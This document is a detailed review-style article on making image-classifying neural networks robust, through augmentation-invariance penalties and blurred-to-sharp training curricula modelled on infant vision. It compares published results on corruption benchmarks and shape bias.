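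The loss rewards invariance, most strongly in the later layers, so a rise in invariance is to be expected. It is more informative that training took only about 10 percent longer and accuracy did not fall. Hernández-García and colleagues reported an accuracy of 92.2 percent, compared with 91.5 percent for the ordinary network, a difference of about 70 of the 10,000 test pictures.

The thesis repeated the comparison using other networks and data, and accuracy did not always improve. The figures are percentages of test images classified correctly.

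| Network and data | Ordinary training | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| All-convolutional network, CIFAR-10 | 91.48 | 92.47 |
| Wide residual network, CIFAR-10 | 94.58 | 94.86 |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-10 | 94.88 | 93.98 |
| All-convolutional network, Tiny ImageNet | 51.09 | 52.57 |
| Wide residual network, Tiny ImageNet | 61.49 | 61.23 |

Accuracy rose in three cases and fell in two. The penalised networks may have been at a disadvantage, because the learning rates and other settings came from earlier work that had tuned them for ordinary training.

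Some of the gains may also come from including several copies of each image in a batch. *Regularising for invariance to data augmentation improves supervised learning* (Botev, Bauer and De, 2022) measured the effects of the extra copies and the penalty separately. A wide residual network trained on CIFAR-100 reached 74.1 percent accuracy with one copy of each image per batch and 75.0 percent with sixteen. Adding a penalty for disagreement between the predictions for different copies raised accuracy to 75.9 percent. On ImageNet, the extra copies raised a larger network's accuracy from 78.2 to 79.3 percent, and the penalty raised it to 80.1 percent. Roughly half of the improvement therefore came from having several copies in the batch. This penalty applied only to the final predictions, not to the inner layers, but the extra copies may also have contributed to the 2019 result, because the 2019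 paper does not make clear whether the ordinary network also received several copies per batch.

### The same idea without labels

The invariance penalty needs no labels, only a record of which copies came from the same photograph. Salazar, Liang and colleagues describe a similar penalty in *Invariant representation learning for robust deep networks*, which reduces the difference between a network's inner activations for a clean input and for a noisy copy. Their penalty originated in speech recognition, so the idea does not depend on the comparison with visual cortex.

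Rewarding similar responses to altered copies of an image became central to self-supervised learning, in which a network learns from unlabelled data. In the contrastive form, training rewards similar representations for two altered views of a picture and different representations for different pictures. The views usually differ by random cropping and changes of colour, though some researchers use neighbouring video frames instead. *Representation Learning via Invariant Causal Mechanisms* (Mitrovic, McWilliams and colleagues, 2020) added an explicit invariance constraint to the artificial classification task that such a network trains on.

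Hernández-García's thesis classifies data augmentation invariance as a contrastive loss too, because the ratio compares related pictures with all the pictures in the batch. Data augmentation invariance differs from the usual contrastive methods mainly because it acts on many layers, with increasing weight, and is used alongside an ordinary classification loss.

A network can also gain invariance after training. *Post-Training Augmentation Invariance* (2025) describes a small adapter that processes the output of a trained network whose weights stay fixed. The paper reports that the adapter raised accuracy on noisy images from 58 to 86 percent and left the representation of clean images almost unchanged. Noise was one of the transformations the adapter learned to tolerate, so this is again a gain on a distortion seen in training.

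### Testing beyond the trained transformations

The invariance scores in the 2019 paper were all measured with the kinds of transformation used in training, at half strength, so they do not measure whether the network would tolerate noise, blur or fog. Hernández-García and colleagues published a longer workshop version in 2020 that covers more networks and data but uses the same kind of test. The invariance scores in the thesis also come from this kind of test. Of the 15 corruptions in CIFAR-10-C, changes in brightness and contrast would count as seen distortions for this network, and added noise as a dissimilar one. None of the three publications reports a result on CIFAR-10-C.

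The thesis contains one test of a different kind, on adversarial perturbations. It follows up a proposal by Hernandez-Garcia and Konig (2019), in *Learning Representational Invariance Instead of Categorization*, to replace the classification loss with one that rewards similar activations for altered copies of one photograph and, separately, for different photographs of the same category. They expected the resulting features to be harder to attack.

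When the network was trained only for invariance on the ten categories of CIFAR-10, its activations collapsed into two clusters, roughly animals and vehicles, and it could not tell the ten categories apart. The thesis therefore used only two categories, cars and dogs. An ordinary network classified 98.9 percent of the clean pictures correctly, and the network trained only for invariance 98.7 percent. Under a multi-step attack with a bound of 0.03, accuracy fell to 7.6 percent for the ordinary network and 62.0 percent for the other. Under a weaker, single-step attack, the accuracies were 31.5 and 88.5 percent.

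These differences are large, and the network had no adversarial training. But separating two easily distinguished categories is much easier than separating ten, and the thesis lists only standard attacks, not one adapted to a network trained without a classification loss. The method also differs from the 2019 penalty because it removes the classification loss and uses the labels to group pictures by category.

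*AugMix* (Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues, 2019) provides better evidence on corruptions. Its method trains a network on each original image together with two AugMix copies, and penalises differences between the three sets of predicted probabilities. The penalty is the average divergence of the three sets from their mean. The team excluded contrast, brightness and other operations that overlap with the corruptions in the benchmark, CIFAR-10-C. An all-convolutional network trained this way got 15.0 percent wrong on the benchmark, compared with 30.8 percent after standard training.

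A method that rewards similar responses can greatly reduce errors on corruptions left out of training. It is unclear how much the reward contributes, because the training images also changed. *Puzzle Mix* (2020) dropped the penalty for differing responses and instead merged pairs of AugMix images into single training images. On CIFAR-100-C, its error was about 2.3 percentage points lower than AugMix's 32.2 percent. The merging may have helped, but the penalty was not necessary to reach an error that low.

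In *Do We Still Need Rotation-Invariant Architectures?*, Chowdhury, Pratamasunu and Fukui (2026) trained ten kinds of network to classify three-dimensional objects represented as clouds of points. They added a penalty for differences between a network's final representations of a clean object and of three altered copies: one rotated, one with Gaussian noise, and one with part of its surface hidden. They then tested the networks on 15 corruptions from an independently designed benchmark.

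Accuracy rose by an average of 13.4 points for a simulated laser scan, which leaves parts of the surface missing, and by 10.5 points for hidden surfaces. Both resemble the third training alteration, and both had been hard for the ordinary networks. Stray background points were even harder, with an initial accuracy of 29.9 percent. Unlike the other two, they resemble none of the training alterations, and accuracy on them fell by 1.4 points. Among the corruptions that the researchers classed as untrained, the largest gain was 5.8 points for impulse noise, which arguably resembles the Gaussian noise used in training.

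Chowdhury and colleagues also trained networks on the same altered copies without the penalty. These networks made the same two large gains but lost 5 to 6 points on rotation, shear and distortion, while the penalised networks lost at most 1.3. So the altered copies produced the robustness, and the penalty reduced these losses. The experiment used point clouds rather than photographs, and the penalty acted only on the final representation. But no comparably controlled result suggests that rewarding invariance to one set of changes protects a network against unrelated ones.

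Zaidi and colleagues found a more modest benefit. Invariance seems to help a network apply its tolerance of a known distortion to categories it has seen only undistorted. They trained networks on faces and on ImageNet, applying a transformation such as blur or noise to only some of the categories. When only a few categories were transformed, the networks classified transformed pictures from those categories almost perfectly, because they used the transformation itself as a clue to the category, but they failed on transformed pictures from the other categories. As the number of transformed categories grew, accuracy on transformed pictures from the remaining categories improved in step with the invariance of the units. However, networks trained on one transformation generally remained weak on other transformations.

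### Augmentation and similarity to human IT

Before they designed the penalty, some of the same researchers asked whether augmentation alone makes a network more like the brain. In *Deep neural networks trained with heavier data augmentation* (2018), Hernández-García, Mehrer and colleagues trained two networks on ImageNet with either light or heavier augmentation. The light version only flipped, shifted and cropped the images. The heavier version also rotated, rescaled and slanted them, and changed their brightness and contrast.

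The researchers compared the networks with brain scans of 15 people who had viewed 92 pictures of isolated objects. Individual units cannot be matched with individual neurons, so the comparison used pairs of pictures. For each of the 4,186 possible pairs, the researchers calculated how different the two response patterns were in human IT, and did the same for the network. They then compared the two rankings of the pairs by difference. A network scores highly if the pairs that produce similar responses in the network also produce similar activity in IT.

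Heavier augmentation made a wide residual network considerably more similar to the inferior temporal cortex. The increase was small but statistically significant in an all-convolutional network. Both networks became less accurate on ImageNet, so better classification does not explain the increased similarity.

Because the experiment applied several transformations together, the researchers could not tell which of them mattered. They did not include a network trained without augmentation, because its much lower accuracy would probably have affected the similarity by itself. They also did not test whether the more IT-like networks performed better on distorted images. Both the 2019 paper and the thesis leave open whether the invariance penalty would increase the similarity further.

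### How augmentation rearranges clean pictures

Training a network to respond alike to altered copies of an image does not determine how it arranges the unaltered images relative to one another. To study this arrangement, He, Williams and Harvey (2026), in *How Data Augmentation Shapes Neural Representations*, trained networks on CIFAR-10 with different types and strengths of augmentation and recorded how each responded to the same 10,000 unaltered test images.

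The responses at one layer form a cloud of 10,000 points. He and colleagues treated two clouds as having the same shape if one can be moved, resized, rotated or mirrored to coincide with the other. In symbols, the distance between two shapes is

ρ = arccos( max over O of Tr[ Z₂ᵀ Z₁ O ] ),

where Z₁ and Z₂ are the two clouds after centring and rescaling, and O runs over all rotations and reflections. The result is an angle, and it is zero when the shapes are identical.

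As the researchers increased the strength of an augmentation, the shape changed along a smooth path. The path was regular enough that they could estimate how much noise a network had been trained with by looking only at its responses to clean pictures. The angles between the paths for eight types of augmentation ranged from about 60 to 81 degrees, whereas unrelated directions in a space of about a million dimensions would almost always meet at close to 90. The paths for related types, such as two geometric transformations, tended somewhat to cluster.

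Rotation and noise, for example, change a network's representation in largely separate ways, with a small shared component. This fits the narrow transfer that Chowdhury and colleagues measured, although He and colleagues did not test their networks on corrupted pictures. They found that averaging the predictions of networks trained with two augmentations tended to improve accuracy more when the angle between the two paths was wider.

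They also compared these changes with the effect of starting from different random weights. The noise they added inside square patches of the training pictures had to reach a standard deviation of about 0.2 before its effect on the shape clearly exceeded the difference between random starts. With weaker noise, a researcher who trained one network with augmentation and one without, each from a different start, could easily mistake the effect of the starting weights for that of the augmentation.

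## Starting with blurred images and sharpening them during training

Hernández-García and colleagues altered their training images in the same ways throughout training. Other researchers have tried a curriculum, a training schedule in which the images change in a set order. Their images go from blurred to sharp, to imitate the way an infant's sight sharpens.

### Two opposing claims about early blur

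Children treated for cataracts that were present from birth often have trouble with faces later, even though they can see fine detail. The usual explanation is that they missed a critical period early in life when the brain needs normal visual experience. Vogelsang, Gilad-Gutnick and colleagues (2018), in *Potential downside of high initial visual acuity*, proposed instead that these children have trouble because they skip the blurry vision of a newborn, as their sight after treatment is already much sharper. Early blur may lead the visual system to combine information over larger areas, which would help it to take in a face as a whole.

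Researchers tested this idea on a convolutional network that learned to recognise faces. When training began with blurred photographs and moved on to sharp ones, the network developed larger receptive fields, meaning its units combined information from wider patches of the picture. It also recognised faces over a wider range of blur than networks trained on other schedules. According to the National Eye Institute's press release *NIH-funded study proposes blurry vision in babies may guide brain development* (2018), the receptive fields stayed large after the switch to sharp photographs, even if the blurred stage was short.

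Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017) found in *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks* that early blur can do lasting damage. They first trained a network on blurred CIFAR-10 pictures, made by shrinking the originals from 32 by 32 pixels to 8 by 8 and enlarging them again. They then trained it on sharp pictures for 160 epochs, the same number a comparison network received without any blur. If the blur lasted beyond the first 40 to 60 epochs, the network never caught up, and its final error was up to three times as high. When they instead blurred the pictures for 40 epochs at different points in training, the damage was greatest around epoch 30, and later blurring did little or no harm.

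Networks recovered fully from early training on upside-down pictures or scrambled labels. Even replacing every picture with random noise during this period did less damage than blur. Achille and colleagues suggest that this is because a network learns nothing about pictures from noise, but learns from blurred pictures that there is no fine detail to find.

To find out why timing matters, they measured how strongly the network's answers depend on its weights, using a quantity called the Fisher information:

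tr(F) = average over x and y of ‖ ∇_w log p_w(y | x) ‖²

Here p_w(y | x) is the probability that a network with weights w gives label y for picture x, and the gradient ∇_w measures how much the log of that probability changes when the weights shift slightly. The labels y are drawn from the network's own probabilities. The total rose steeply early in training and fell once accuracy levelled off, and the network's sensitivity to blur followed the same curve. A network trained on blurred pictures relied mostly on its top layer. The middle layers regained their importance if the blur ended early, but the balance between layers hardly changed if it ended late.

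The two findings do not directly contradict each other. Vogelsang's team measured accuracy across a range of blur levels, while Achille's team measured it only on sharp images. Early blur could raise accuracy across the range while lowering it on sharp images.

### The Visual Acuity Curriculum

Raj and Gandhi (2025), in *Mimicking Human Visual Development for Learning Robust Image Representations*, extended the idea from faces to objects and tested it on corrupted images. Their Visual Acuity Curriculum uses Gaussian blur, whose strength depends on a standard deviation σ, measured in pixels. At σ = 2, each blurred pixel's value comes mostly from pixels within about four pixels of it, which is a large distance in a CIFAR-10 image 32 pixels wide.

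On CIFAR-10, training lasts 200 epochs:

- 13 epochs at σ = 2
- 27 epochs at σ = 1
- 160 epochs that are nominally sharp

The blurred stages take up the first fifth of training. The blur halves at each stage, and each blurred stage lasts about twice as long as the one before. This loosely imitates infants, whose sight improves quickly at first and more slowly later. For ImageNet-100, a 100-category subset of ImageNet with larger pictures, the schedule starts with one epoch at σ = 8 and reaches the nominally sharp stage after 20 of 100 epochs.

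The last stage is only nominally sharp because Raj and Gandhi noticed that networks quickly lost the ability to recognise blurred pictures once the blur stopped. They therefore added replay, which keeps bringing back the earlier levels of blur. If stage j lasts n_j epochs, each picture in stage k receives the blur of stage j with probability

p_j = n_j / (n_1 + … + n_k), for j ≤ k.

In the second CIFAR-10 stage, 32.5 percent of the pictures still have the stronger blur. In the last stage, 6.5 percent have the stronger blur and 13.5 percent the weaker one, so 20 percent of the pictures remain blurred until training ends. The 40 fully blurred epochs plus a fifth of the other 160 are equivalent to 72 blurred epochs out of 200, or 36 percent of the run. The curriculum is therefore ordinary augmentation with a fixed mixture of sharp and blurred pictures for four fifths of its length.

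### Gains and costs

Raj and Gandhi compared the curriculum with ordinary training on seven combinations of network and data. The figures are percentages of wrong answers, and the corruption error is the undivided mCE. The CIFAR-10 figures are averages of three runs, and the ImageNet-100 figures come from a single run.

| Network and data | Clean error, ordinary | Clean error, curriculum | Corruption error, ordinary | Corruption error, curriculum |
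|---|---|---|---|---|
| All-convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 6.13 | 6.77 | 31.19 | 27.83 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 5.24 | 6.92 | 25.03 | 18.78 |
| ResNet-56, CIFAR-10 | 6.55 | 10.37 | 28.67 | 20.37 |
| MobileNet-v2, CIFAR-10 | 14.66 | 16.90 | 33.03 | 29.60 |
| ConvNeXt, CIFAR-10 | 7.07 | 7.66 | 17.00 | 16.39 |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet-100 | 13.12 | 15.24 | 53.66 | 49.23 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet-100 | 10.96 | 15.98 | 51.86 | 49.03 |

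In every case, the corruption error fell and the clean error rose. ResNet-56's corruption error fell the most, by 8.3 points, but its clean error rose by more than half. ConvNeXt, a newer design that was already the most robust of the CIFAR-10 networks, improved by only 0.6 points on corrupted images and got worse by about as much on clean ones. The trade looks poor for ResNet-50, which lost 5.0 points on clean images and gained 2.8 on corrupted ones. Raj and Gandhi call the loss of clean accuracy marginal, which is fair for ConvNeXt and the all-convolutional network but not for ResNet-56 or ResNet-50. Starting with stronger blur raises the clean error further. On ImageNet-100, ResNet-18 misclassified 14.2 percent of clean images when the schedule started at σ = 4, 15.2 percent at σ = 8 and 17.5 percent at σ = 16.

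The curriculum also reduced corruption error when combined with other augmentation methods. In a separate experiment with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, adding it to RandAugment, which applies randomly chosen image operations, lowered corruption error from 18.77 to 14.59 percent but raised clean error from 4.97 to 6.08 percent. With MixUp, which blends pairs of images and their labels, corruption error fell only from 19.00 to 18.66 percent. Raj and Gandhi did not test these methods with a constant share of blurred images, so the gain with RandAugment may come from the blur rather than its schedule.

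Adversarial training with an L2 bound had the lowest corruption error of any single method in that experiment, 16.29 percent, and a clean error of 6.24 percent. The curriculum alone did not reach a corruption error that low in any of the paper's tests. Adding it to adversarial training lowered the corruption error slightly, to 15.82 percent, but raised the clean error to 9.01 percent. The curriculum does little to defend against attacks. An attack with a bound of 2/255 succeeded 50.4 percent of the time after curriculum training, compared with 54.3 percent after ordinary training.

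### Does the order matter?

None of these comparisons separates the effect of the order in which blurred images appear from the effect of including them at all. To separate the two, Raj and Gandhi trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with several other schedules.

| Schedule | Clean error | Corruption error |
|---|---|---|
| Visual Acuity Curriculum | 6.63 | 17.58 |
| Equal blurred stages: 20 epochs at σ = 2, 20 at σ = 1, 160 sharp | 7.07 | 17.99 |
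| 20 percent of pictures blurred at σ = 2 throughout | 6.18 | 18.02 |
| Blur fixed at σ = 2, share of blurred pictures gradually falling | 6.33 | 20.28 |
| 20 epochs at σ = 2, then 180 sharp, no replay | 20.21 | 23.52 |
| Reversed: 13 epochs sharp, 27 at σ = 1, 160 at σ = 2 | 14.95 | 35.98 |
| All pictures blurred at σ = 2 throughout | 67.67 | 68.16 |

Constant blur (the 20 percent row) achieved 6.6 of the curriculum's 7.0 points of improvement over ordinary training without progressing from blurred to sharp images, and its clean error was lower than the curriculum's. The baseline of 24.60 percent for ordinary training comes from another comparison in the paper, which has identical figures for the curriculum.

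Raj and Gandhi take the remaining 0.44 points as evidence that a blurred start helps. This is weak evidence, because their own results for the curriculum with the same network and data differ by 1.2 points between experiments (18.78 and 17.58). The two schedules also differ in more than order, since the curriculum blurs 36 percent of its pictures instead of 20 and uses two strengths of blur instead of one. The amount of blur seems to matter. When Raj and Gandhi lengthened the blurred stages from 5 to 40 percent of training, the corruption error fell from about 19 to 17.3 percent. Under the replay rule, that change raises the overall share of blurred pictures from about 10 to 64 percent.

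The reversed schedule's poor result is even harder to interpret. The network spends its last 160 epochs mainly on blurred pictures, which make up between 84 and 94 percent of all the pictures it sees, depending on whether replay applies. It would probably do badly on sharp pictures whether or not order matters. The study lacks a shuffled control, a network that receives exactly the curriculum's blurred and sharp pictures in random order, which some later studies of richer schedules include.

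Raj and Gandhi attribute the 20.21 percent clean error of the run without replay to forgetting, but a network that forgets what it learned from blurred images should get worse at blurred images, not at the sharp ones it has just trained on for 180 epochs. The lasting damage that Achille and colleagues describe would fit better. However, their networks tolerated more than 20 epochs of blur, and the schedule with equal stages also starts with 20 epochs at σ = 2 and ends with a clean error of only 7.07 percent. The training run may also have gone wrong for some other reason, so the result needs repeating.

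### Staged and mixed blur in other studies

Several other groups have tested the order more directly, and most found that mixing works better. In *Blurred Images Lead to Bad Local Minima*, Katzhendler and Weinshall (2019) repeated the face experiment of Vogelsang and colleagues with the same kind of network, using 43,800 greyscale photographs of 438 people. Katzhendler and Weinshall point out that in the original results, the network that started on blurred faces did worse on sharp faces than one trained only on sharp faces. It scored higher only when the average included blurred test pictures.

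Katzhendler and Weinshall then trained another network on a mixture of sharp and blurred faces for all 500 epochs. At every level of blur, it did better than the network trained on blurred faces for 250 epochs and then sharp faces for 250. In another test, a network trained on blurred faces for 250 epochs and then on the mixture for 500 did worse than one trained only on the mixture for 500 epochs. They suggest that early blur moves the weights to a poor starting point for later training.

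They also tested whether larger receptive fields are useful in themselves by training a simple classifier on each network's learned features to recognise new faces, indoor scenes and flowers. Starting with blur produced larger receptive fields, but the resulting features worked less well on these tasks than those of the network trained only on sharp faces.

Starting with blurred images may still work well for faces. Jang and Tong (2021), in *Convolutional neural networks trained with a developmental sequence*, reduced the blur in five stages, from σ = 8 to none, for networks trained on either faces or the 1,000 ImageNet categories. The face network remained tolerant of blur to the end and came close to human accuracy on blurred faces. The object network lost its tolerance during the second stage, when its accuracy on strongly blurred pictures fell from 19.2 percent to 0.37 percent, where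 guessing would give 0.1 percent. By the end it was hardly better on blurred objects than a network trained without blur. A deeper network, VGG-19, showed the same pattern, and so did networks trained only on dog breeds or only on bird species.

Jang and Tong's explanation is that the face network had almost nothing left to learn by the second stage, so training on sharper pictures changed its weights very little. The object network could still improve a lot by using fine detail, and learning to do so overwrote what it had learned from blur. Brains may be less prone to this overwriting because they become less changeable with age. *Computationally Probing the Role of Time‐Limited Neuronal Plasticity in Early Visual Development* imitates this loss of changeability by varying the size of the weight corrections during training, and describes the benefits of the blurred-to-sharp order in earlier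 work as incomplete. *Potential role of developmental experience in the emergence of the parvo-magno distinction* says only that the order may help "at least in the domain of face recognition".

For objects, replay makes a large difference. In *Training for object recognition with increasing spatial frequency*, Avberšek, Zeman and Op de Beeck (2021) trained a small network, MobileNet, on ImageNet with blur matched to infants' sight from birth to eight months. After staged training without replay, the network got none of the blurriest pictures right, the same as a network trained only on sharp ones. With replay, it got 32 percent right, but its accuracy on sharp pictures was 51 percent, compared with 60 percent after ordinary training. Avberšek and colleagues call the version with replay "mixed training", although it still proceeds in stages. Their experiment shows that blurred pictures have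 to keep appearing during training, but not whether the stages help, because they did not train a network on a constant mixture for comparison.

In *Does training with blurred images bring convolutional neural networks closer to humans*, Yoshihara, Fukiage and Nishida (2023) trained AlexNet to sort pictures into 16 categories, with eight random starts for each training schedule. Blurring half of the pictures throughout training gave the network roughly human tolerance of blur. Starting with blurred pictures and moving to sharp ones, with the last third of training entirely sharp, brought only a tiny improvement over training on sharp pictures alone. Changing the learning rate or training for up to twice as long did not help the blurred-to-sharp network.

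These results agree with Raj and Gandhi's on replay, but not on the value of starting with blurred images. No study here tests their exact schedule against a mixture with the same total blur, so order could still have a small effect. But a constant mixture did better than a blurred-to-sharp schedule without replay in both studies that compared them.

The groups disagree more about whether early blur harms accuracy on sharp pictures. In *Early experience with low-pass filtered images facilitates visual category learning*, Jinsi, Henderson and Tarr (2023) trained ResNet-50 on more than 500 everyday categories, gradually reducing the blur from σ = 5 over the first 50 epochs. Over ten runs, networks that started with blurred greyscale pictures became more accurate than networks that saw only sharp greyscale ones. They kept an advantage when they later learned ImageNet's categories from sharp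 pictures. Early blur helped little with colour pictures, and colour networks were more accurate overall. The advantage in greyscale was also less clear when the learning rate followed a schedule.

Early blur is therefore not always harmful, though it helped only under particular conditions. Achille and colleagues may have found a different result partly because their images stayed equally blurred until they suddenly became sharp. This is only a guess, because Jinsi's team also used different images and a different network.

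### How far the benefit reaches beyond blur

Raj and Gandhi argue that their test does not overlap with their training, because the 15 corruptions do not include Gaussian blur. The test does exclude the distortion used in training, but its average includes four other blurs. Defocus blur in particular is similar to Gaussian blur, and the curriculum's gains on defocus and glass blur are weak evidence of general robustness.

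The gains on Gaussian and impulse noise are more interesting, because noise is a dissimilar distortion. There is a simple reason why training on blur might still help with it. When blurring averages neighbouring pixels, random errors in them partly cancel out. For noise that is independent from pixel to pixel, Gaussian blur reduces the standard deviation by a factor of about

2σ√π,

which is roughly 3.5 at σ = 1 and 7 at σ = 2, while the broad outlines of an object survive. A network that has learned to recognise objects from coarse patterns can average out noise in much the same way. So the features that help with blur can help with noise too, even though the two look nothing alike.

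Averaging does not protect the network when the whole picture becomes brighter or loses contrast, and the curriculum did worse than ordinary training on these two corruptions. Raj and Gandhi suspect that blur removes the few details still visible in dim pictures. They also note that human eyes adapt to low light by a different mechanism, which their curriculum does not imitate.

Jang and Tong (2024), in *Improved modeling of human vision by incorporating robustness to blur*, found much the same division without staging the blur. They trained eight convolutional networks on ImageNet in three ways: on sharp images only, on a strong mixture with equal shares of images at blur levels σ = 0, 1, 2, 4 and 8, and on a weak mixture that was 69 percent sharp, based on measurements of how often objects are out of focus in everyday life. Blur training brought significant improvements on 14 of 19 ImageNet-C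 corruptions (the 15 standard ones and four extras).

The weak mixture raised accuracy on all 19 distortions. The strong mixture helped with every type of noise and blur, and with JPEG compression, pixelation and elastic warping, but not with brightness, contrast, saturation, spatter, fog, frost or snow. Raj and Gandhi do report gains on snow and frost, perhaps because they used smaller images and a different balance of blur.

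Jang and Tong present this as evidence against the finding of Geirhos and colleagues that training on one distortion rarely helps with another. For blur, they have a good case. Their measurements also fit the averaging explanation, since the blur-trained networks responded most strongly to coarser patterns than the ordinary ones did.

Yoshihara and colleagues reached a less hopeful conclusion with different tests. Their mixed network was no better than an ordinary one at recognising pictures partly covered by grey tiles, which people handle easily. It did better on pictures reduced to a middle range of detail, but hardly any better on pictures that kept only fine detail. Even its tolerance of blur depended on the category. When half of the 16 categories had no blurred training pictures, it recognised 5 percent of blurred test pictures from those categories and 87 percent from the others.

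The two teams' results also differ on shape bias. Both tested their networks on pictures that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, and measured the share of answers that matched the shape among those that matched either the shape or the texture. In Yoshihara's networks, mixed blur raised this share only slightly. With Jang and Tong's strong mixture it exceeded 60 percent, though it stayed below the human level. Their weak mixture also had only a small effect, so the strength of the blur probably explains much of the difference between the teams. Yoshihara's team used blur no stronger than σ = 4, while a fifth of the pictures in Jang and Tong's strong mixture were blurred at σ = 8.

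## Following human visual development in acuity, contrast and colour

Jinsi and colleagues point out that an infant's view is low in contrast as well as blurry, but their networks, like most networks trained from blurred to sharp images, imitated mainly the blur. In *Getting into Shape*, Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025) added contrast and colour. Their curriculum, the developmental visual diet (DVD), increases the sharpness, faint detail and colour in training pictures at rates based on measurements of human vision.

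Tim Kietzmann, one of the four researchers, also worked on the 2019 invariance penalty. *Nature Machine Intelligence* has since published a longer paper on the diet, according to Lifeboat Foundation's *A human-inspired pipeline could enhance the training of computer vision models*. The team last revised its preprint, which has the full methods and results, in March 2026.

### Measurements from birth to age 25

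The team gathered published measurements of acuity, contrast sensitivity and colour vision from birth to age 25, and fitted a smooth curve to each.

Eye tests express acuity, the finest detail a person can resolve, as a fraction. Someone with 20/600 vision, roughly a newborn's level, can make out at 20 feet what a person with normal 20/20 vision can make out at 600 feet. Across an object that spans 15 degrees of the visual field, a person with normal vision can resolve about 450 pairs of light and dark stripes, and a newborn about 15.

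Contrast sensitivity matures more slowly than acuity. Although it differs between coarse and fine patterns, the standard diet uses only the peak sensitivity at each age. Lu's team built a version with separate values for patterns of different widths, which produced much the same shape bias.

The team expresses colour vision as a percentage of an adult's ability to tell colours apart, from 0 percent at birth to 100 percent in adulthood.

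The curves look more precise than the evidence justifies. Mohapatra (2026), in *Simulating Infant Senses with Age-Tuned Networks*, notes that researchers have measured each infant sense with different methods and units. One of the contrast studies that Lu's team cites tested macaque monkeys. The team acknowledges that contrast thresholds vary with how researchers measure them and may partly reflect factors other than vision, so it calls its version an approximation.

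Measurements of infant vision combine the effects of an immature eye and an immature brain, and the diet builds both into the training images. Mohapatra separated the two by placing small networks behind filters that imitate an infant's senses. At the newborn stage, a toy's position could not be predicted from the network's activity (R² = 0.00, where 1 would be perfect prediction). A network trained directly on the same filtered input reached 0.57, so the input contained information that the immature network did not extract. An image network is also immature at the start of training, so the diet may count part of an infant's limitation twice.

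### How the diet alters a picture

For acuity, the diet applies Gaussian blur with a standard deviation of

σ = 4 × (20/600) × w / (100 × x),

where w is the width of the picture in pixels and x is the acuity as a fraction. The constants come from the face study by Vogelsang and colleagues, which matched 20/600 vision to σ = 4 on a picture 100 pixels wide. On a 224-pixel picture, σ is about 9 pixels at 20/600, 1.5 at 20/100 and 0.3 at 20/20, where the blur is barely visible.

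The contrast step is less familiar. A Fourier transform describes a picture as a sum of wave patterns, each with its own width, direction and strength. Broad waves carry the overall layout and narrow ones the fine detail. The diet deletes every wave weaker than a threshold and rebuilds the picture from the rest. At an age of t months, the threshold is

T_t = P_max × β × (1 − C_t) / max(t/λ, 1).

Here P_max is the power of the strongest wave in the picture, and C_t is the contrast sensitivity at that age on a scale from 0 to 1. The constant β sets the threshold at birth, and λ is the age in months after which the threshold begins to fall faster. Suppose β is 0.0001 and λ is 100. For a viewer of 200 months with a sensitivity of 0.9, the threshold is 0.0001 × 0.1 / 2, or five millionths of the strongest wave's power. (The team's description switches between power and amplitude. Power is the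 square of amplitude, so the two readings differ a great deal in strength, and anyone repeating the work should check the public code.)

Unlike turning down the contrast of a photograph, this leaves waves above the threshold at full strength, so bold outlines remain bold while faint shading disappears. Much of the fine texture disappears too, because narrow waves are usually weak in photographs.

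For colour, the diet mixes each picture with a grey copy of itself:

I_t = (1 − S_t) × I_grey + S_t × I_colour,

where S_t is the colour sensitivity at that age. Take a reddish pixel with red, green and blue values of 200, 50 and 50, and a grey value of 95. At a sensitivity of 0.25, it becomes about 121, 84 and 84, a greyish pink.

A setting called α determines how many months the simulated viewer ages per epoch. The team chose three variants for its main experiments and trained each for 300 epochs.

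| Variant | Months per epoch (α) | Threshold at birth (β) | λ in months | Epoch at which age 25 is reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DVD-S | 1 | 0.0001 | 100 | 300 |
| DVD-B | 2 | 0.0001 | 150 | 150 |
| DVD-P | 4 | 0.0004 | 50 | 75 |

DVD-S spreads the simulated visual development over the whole training run, while DVD-P completes it in a quarter of the run. Lu's team set the ageing rate for convenience and does not claim that an epoch matches a particular number of waking hours or objects seen.

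The main network was a ResNet-50 trained on ecoset, which contains 1.5 million photographs in 565 everyday categories. The comparison network had the same design and training pictures, but was trained without the developmental visual diet. Training for both networks also included ordinary augmentation, including rotation, changes of brightness and perspective, conversion to greyscale, and some Gaussian blur, so the comparison network had also seen some blurred and grey pictures.

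### Measuring shape bias

The team expected the diet to make networks rely on shape, and tested this with the same kind of mixed shape-and-texture pictures as the blur studies. Software makes them by style transfer, the technique that can repaint a holiday photograph in the manner of Van Gogh. The standard set has 1,280 of them in 16 categories, such as a bear with the surface of a clock. With N for the number of answers that match each cue, the score is

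shape bias = N_shape / (N_shape + N_texture)

If a network's answer matches the shape in 30 pictures out of 100, the texture in 10 and neither in 60, its shape bias is 30/40, or 0.75, because the score excludes the other 60 answers. Lu's team calculated the score separately for each category and reported the median.

People score about 0.96, according to earlier work cited by Lu and colleagues. The ordinary ResNet-50 scored 0.34, and the three diet variants scored between 0.70 and 0.90. The higher scores came with some loss of accuracy, and each variant strikes a different balance between the two.

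The team found these compromises by trying combinations of four values of α, four of β and three of λ on a smaller version of ecoset, with added categories needed for the shape test. It then used the chosen settings on ecoset and ImageNet without further tuning. That is good practice with regard to the training images, but the team chose the settings partly by shape bias, so the best scores are probably slightly too high, though the difference from 0.34 is far too large for this to explain.

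In DVD-B, a strong shape bias appeared by a simulated age of 20 months, after only ten epochs, and lasted to the end of training. By contrast, Jang and Tong's object networks lost their tolerance of blur once the pictures became sharper. The difference might be due to the low learning rate Lu's team used, which limits how fast later training can overwrite earlier learning, or to the contrast threshold, which continues to remove weak detail for many simulated years. The team did not test either explanation.

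Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, doubt that the standard test measures shape bias well. In their example, a network that gets 8 percent of shapes and 2 percent of textures right has the same shape bias, 0.8, as one that gets 80 and 20 percent right, though the first rarely recognises either. A network can also raise its score by getting worse at textures, without getting better at shapes.

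This second possibility could apply to the diet, since deleting weak waves removes a lot of texture from the training pictures. Lu's team plotted shape and texture answers separately, and the diet-trained network gave more shape answers and fewer texture answers than a shuffled control. So in that comparison, at least, the difference does not come from a loss of texture alone.

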